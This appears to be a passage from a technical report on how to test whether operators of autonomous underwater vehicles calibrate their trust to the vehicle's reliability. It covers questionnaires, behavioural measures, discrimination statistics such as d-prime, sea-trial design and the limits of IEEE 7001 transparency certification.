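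Questions about trust interrupt the work if asked during a mission and depend on memory if asked afterwards. Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that the most widely used published checklist is less sensitive than other measures and biased towards positive answers. Even an accurate answer about trust doesn't show what someone will do. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) describes a scale with two questions, whether people trust the machine and whether they are prepared to rely on it, plus space to explain. Separating the two questions suits AUV operators, who may trust a vehicle and still refuse to risk it under ice.

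### Watching what operators do

Testers can record operators' actions without interrupting them, but trust is only one possible reason for each action.

| Action | What it may indicate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a vehicle early | Low trust | An approaching storm, or fear of blame |
| Letting a mission continue | High trust | Too much other work, or no working link |
| Accepting a map without checking it | High trust | A deadline, or no means of checking |
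| Checking the status repeatedly | Low trust | Boredom, or a standing order |
| Deciding quickly | High trust | An easy decision |

An operator with little trust in the software may still follow its advice if they trust their own judgement even less. Kohn and colleagues therefore recommend combining behavioural measures with self-reports. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship between the two kinds of measure and others that found large differences, including one in which people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability did not match how they used it.

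A simulator also makes early recalls easier to judge. Testers can run the rest of the mission without the recall, then count how many recalls saved a vehicle and how many ended a dive that would have succeeded.

### Testing mental models

Operators can make the right decision for the wrong reason, and that reasoning will fail when conditions change. Testers can check operators' understanding by asking them to predict, for example, what the vehicle will do after an hour without contact, or which faults would leave gaps in the position log. The correct answers come from the vehicle's design or a simulation. Predictions test understanding better than the self-ratings used in the AUV explanation experiment.

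In their experiment on advice about uncrewed vehicles, Gegoff and colleagues counted the acceptance of good advice as correct only if the participant also identified whether the information behind it was accurate. This helps detect people who agree with the software out of habit.

Mental-model tests can miss whether operators know how often things go wrong. An operator may know how a leak alarm triggers an abort but not that four out of five alarms are false. Operators who answer correctly in a quiet room may also still act wrongly in an emergency.

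### Designing the comparison

A basic experiment needs four conditions, in which operators work with or without the new aid and with a vehicle that performs well or badly. If the aid calibrates trust, it should make operators distinguish more sharply between the good vehicle and the bad one. If it only raises trust, they will rely more on both.

Gegoff and colleagues used a similar design, but with novices. To keep the difficulty equal, they made 90 of the 120 missions identical for the more and less reliable software. Average trust was 3.1 out of 5 for the more reliable software and 2.3 for the less reliable. Extra information about the software's reasoning did not change trust, but it raised the share of correct advice that participants accepted from 88 to 94 per cent, a benefit that a trust questionnaire alone would not have shown. It did not make participants better at rejecting wrong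 advice. With the extra information, they rejected 76 per cent of the wrong advice from the less reliable software but only 65 per cent from the more reliable software.

Gegoff and colleagues told participants beforehand that the software was either "highly reliable" or "only reasonably reliable", so the difference in trust may partly reflect what participants were told. AUV testers should give everyone the same introduction, unless they are testing whether telling operators about reliability helps.

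Participants also learned after every mission whether the software had been right, whereas AUV operators may wait hours to find out, or never find out. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser only if they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong was as persuasive as one that had always been right. An aid that works well with instant feedback could therefore fail at sea, so testers should withhold results until the end of each simulated dive.

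The experiment must include enough wrong outputs to measure how often operators reject them. If a vehicle is right 95 per cent of the time, only about 5 in every 100 outputs will be wrong, so testers would need about 400 outputs to get 20 wrong ones.

Testers also need to know how well people do unaided, which Gegoff and colleagues acknowledge their design could not show. In mine hunting, an analyst can judge an image alone, then see the software's answer and decide again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice, 20 of which used this two-step method. It allows researchers to calculate two rates:

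- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong and the software is right. An analyst who does so for 15 of 20 such images scores 75 per cent.
- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep the right answer when the software is wrong. An analyst who does so for 4 of 10 such images scores 40 per cent, and gives in to bad advice too easily.

The method suits analysts better than mission supervisors, who get most of their information from the vehicle and have little basis for an independent first answer.

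### An aid that calibrates and one that only reassures

Suppose an AUV brings back 100 strips of sonar data and marks them all as complete, but only 80 are usable. Without an aid, operators accept 70 per cent of both the usable and the faulty strips, so they cannot tell them apart. Testers then try one display that puts a green tick beside every strip and another that shows evidence of each strip's quality, such as the position error and sample images. A decision is right if the operator accepts a usable strip or rejects a faulty one.

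| Display | Usable strips accepted | Faulty strips accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 62 of 100 |
| Green ticks | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 74 of 100 |
| Evidence | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 88 of 100 |

With the ticks, operators make 12 more right decisions, but only because they are more willing to accept any strip, and they also let through four more faulty ones. Only the evidence display improves discrimination, the ability to tell usable strips from faulty ones.

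Overall accuracy hides this because most of the strips are usable:

Accuracy = b × A + (1 − b) × R

Here *b* is the share of outputs that are right, A is the correct acceptance rate and R is the correct rejection rate. With *b* at 80 per cent, A counts four times as much as R. Someone who accepts every strip without looking would be right 80 times out of 100, more often than the operators with the green ticks. Someone who accepts 80 per cent of the usable strips and rejects 80 per cent of the faulty ones would also be right 80 times, but let through 4 faulty strips instead of 20. On a difficult seabed where only 30 of 100 strips were usable, the same ticks would reduce the number of right decisions from 42 to 34.

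The ticks also prevent 16 rejections of usable strips. They therefore do more harm than good if accepting a faulty strip is more than four times as bad as rejecting a usable one, which is likely in a mine hunt.

Researchers often summarise discrimination with a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(A) − z(F)

F is the share of wrong outputs that operators accept, and z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. In the example, d′ is 0 without a display, 0 with the ticks and 2.1 with the evidence. Subtracting one rate from the other can mislead, because the gap can change when operators just become more willing to accept outputs. If they go from accepting 69 per cent of right outputs and 31 per cent of wrong ones to accepting 93 and 69 per cent, the gap shrinks from 38 points to 24, but d′ stays at about 1. Testers should still report both acceptance rates, since d′ alone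 doesn't show how many wrong outputs operators accepted.

### Trials at sea

Simulators can't fully reproduce the fatigue, bad weather and risk of losing a vehicle that operators face at sea. But sea trials rarely include enough people or failures to measure accurately how well trust matches reliability.

The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed averaged about 309 participants, but 20 of the 22 used novices. Studies at sea tend to have too few participants. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a trial in which five internally selected participants thought aloud as they took over from a real autonomous surface vessel. This is a reasonable way to find problems with an interface, but five insiders can't show whether the interface calibrates trust.

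Suppose operators' correct rejection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A trial with 10 people using an aid and 10 working without it would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of about 26 points, and would often miss a smaller one. If all 20 people worked both with and without the aid, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.5, the trial would have the same chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points. Half should start with the aid and half without, because people improve with practice.

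Real failures are too rare to rely on for testing. If a vehicle fails on one dive in 20, a trial of 30 dives has a 21 per cent chance of including no failures. Testers can stage safe failures by withholding status messages, displaying an old position or putting blank images into a copy of the data. Participants should know that some faults will be staged, but not which ones. A safety officer needs to see the vehicle's true state throughout and be able to stop the test.

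Novelty can also distort the results. Operators may study a new display closely in the first week and ignore it by the fourth. Kohn and colleagues note that people's general tendency to trust machines matters less as they gain experience, so early ratings may depend more on the operator than on the vehicle. Testers should repeat the measurements after several weeks of ordinary use.

Developers often test their products on their own staff because few other people have the expertise. The paper on the explanation experiment had six authors, two of whom worked for SeeByte, whose software the experiment used. Everyone who tested MIRIAM's effect on situation awareness worked for the maker of the display. Employees may want the product to succeed, or may distrust it because they know about faults that customers don't, so their answers could be biased in either direction. An independent team should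 run the final trial, recruit operators from other organisations and withhold individual answers from the operators' managers. It should also publish its plan for analysing the data before it collects any.

### What IEEE 7001 can certify

A manufacturer may cite a transparency standard as evidence that operators can trust its vehicle. One such standard, IEEE 7001-2021 from the engineering association IEEE, covers autonomous systems in general. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says the standard sets five measurable levels of transparency for each group with an interest in a system. In the draft standard, these groups were users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers.

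Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) helped to write the draft and explain it in *IEEE P7001*. The table shows their abbreviated levels for robots, covering two of the groups.

| Level | What users get | What accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and outputs |
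| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

An assessor checks whether each feature is present, so an AUV buyer could require level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators and then verify that the manufacturer had supplied both. But a vehicle can't answer "why?" while the acoustic link is down, and even a level 5 log is no help if it is lost with the vehicle, as Autosub2's was.

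Compliance with the draft means little on its own, because a system needs only level 1 for one group, which an AUV could reach with a suitable manual. Winfield and colleagues say that merely claiming compliance would be misleading, and that a proper assessment states the level for each group.

Compliance with the standard cannot show that operators' trust matches a vehicle's reliability. The standard requires information to be honest, but its published levels do not set a minimum accuracy for explanations or test whether operators make better decisions with them. Winfield and colleagues also warn that transparency may lead to over-confidence. Even with an excellent manual, the display with the green ticks could lead operators to accept more faulty data.

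### A minimum set of measurements

A programme that wants to know whether its operators' trust is calibrated should record at least the following.

| Measurement | How to collect it | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's performance | Success rates for each function and type of condition, with the number of missions | Gives a standard to compare trust with |
| Operators' expectations | A forecast before each mission and after any surprise | Shows whether expectations follow performance |
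| Operators' decisions | Every acceptance, rejection, recall and extra check, with a one-line reason | Helps to separate doubt from bad weather or orders |
| True outcomes | Checks of all rejected outputs and a random sample of accepted ones | Reveals errors that operators accepted |
| Discrimination | Correct acceptance and correct rejection, with and without the aid, for a good and a bad vehicle | Distinguishes better judgement from greater willingness to accept |
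| Understanding | Five to ten predictions about the vehicle's behaviour | Tests operators' mental models |
| Workload and self-confidence | One rating of each per session | Helps to explain reliance that does not match trust |

If a team checks a random fifth of the outputs it accepted and finds 3 faulty ones, it should estimate that it accepted about 15 faulty outputs in total.

Most of these measurements are quick once the team has a simulator. Gegoff and colleagues fitted training, 20 practice missions and 120 test missions into two and a half hours, so an operator could complete sessions with and without an aid in a day. The team should repeat the test after any major change to the vehicle's software or the display. Before testing, it should decide what result would make it reject the aid. One sensible rule is to reject any aid that makes operators worse at spotting wrong outputs from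 either vehicle, even if they say they trust the vehicle more.
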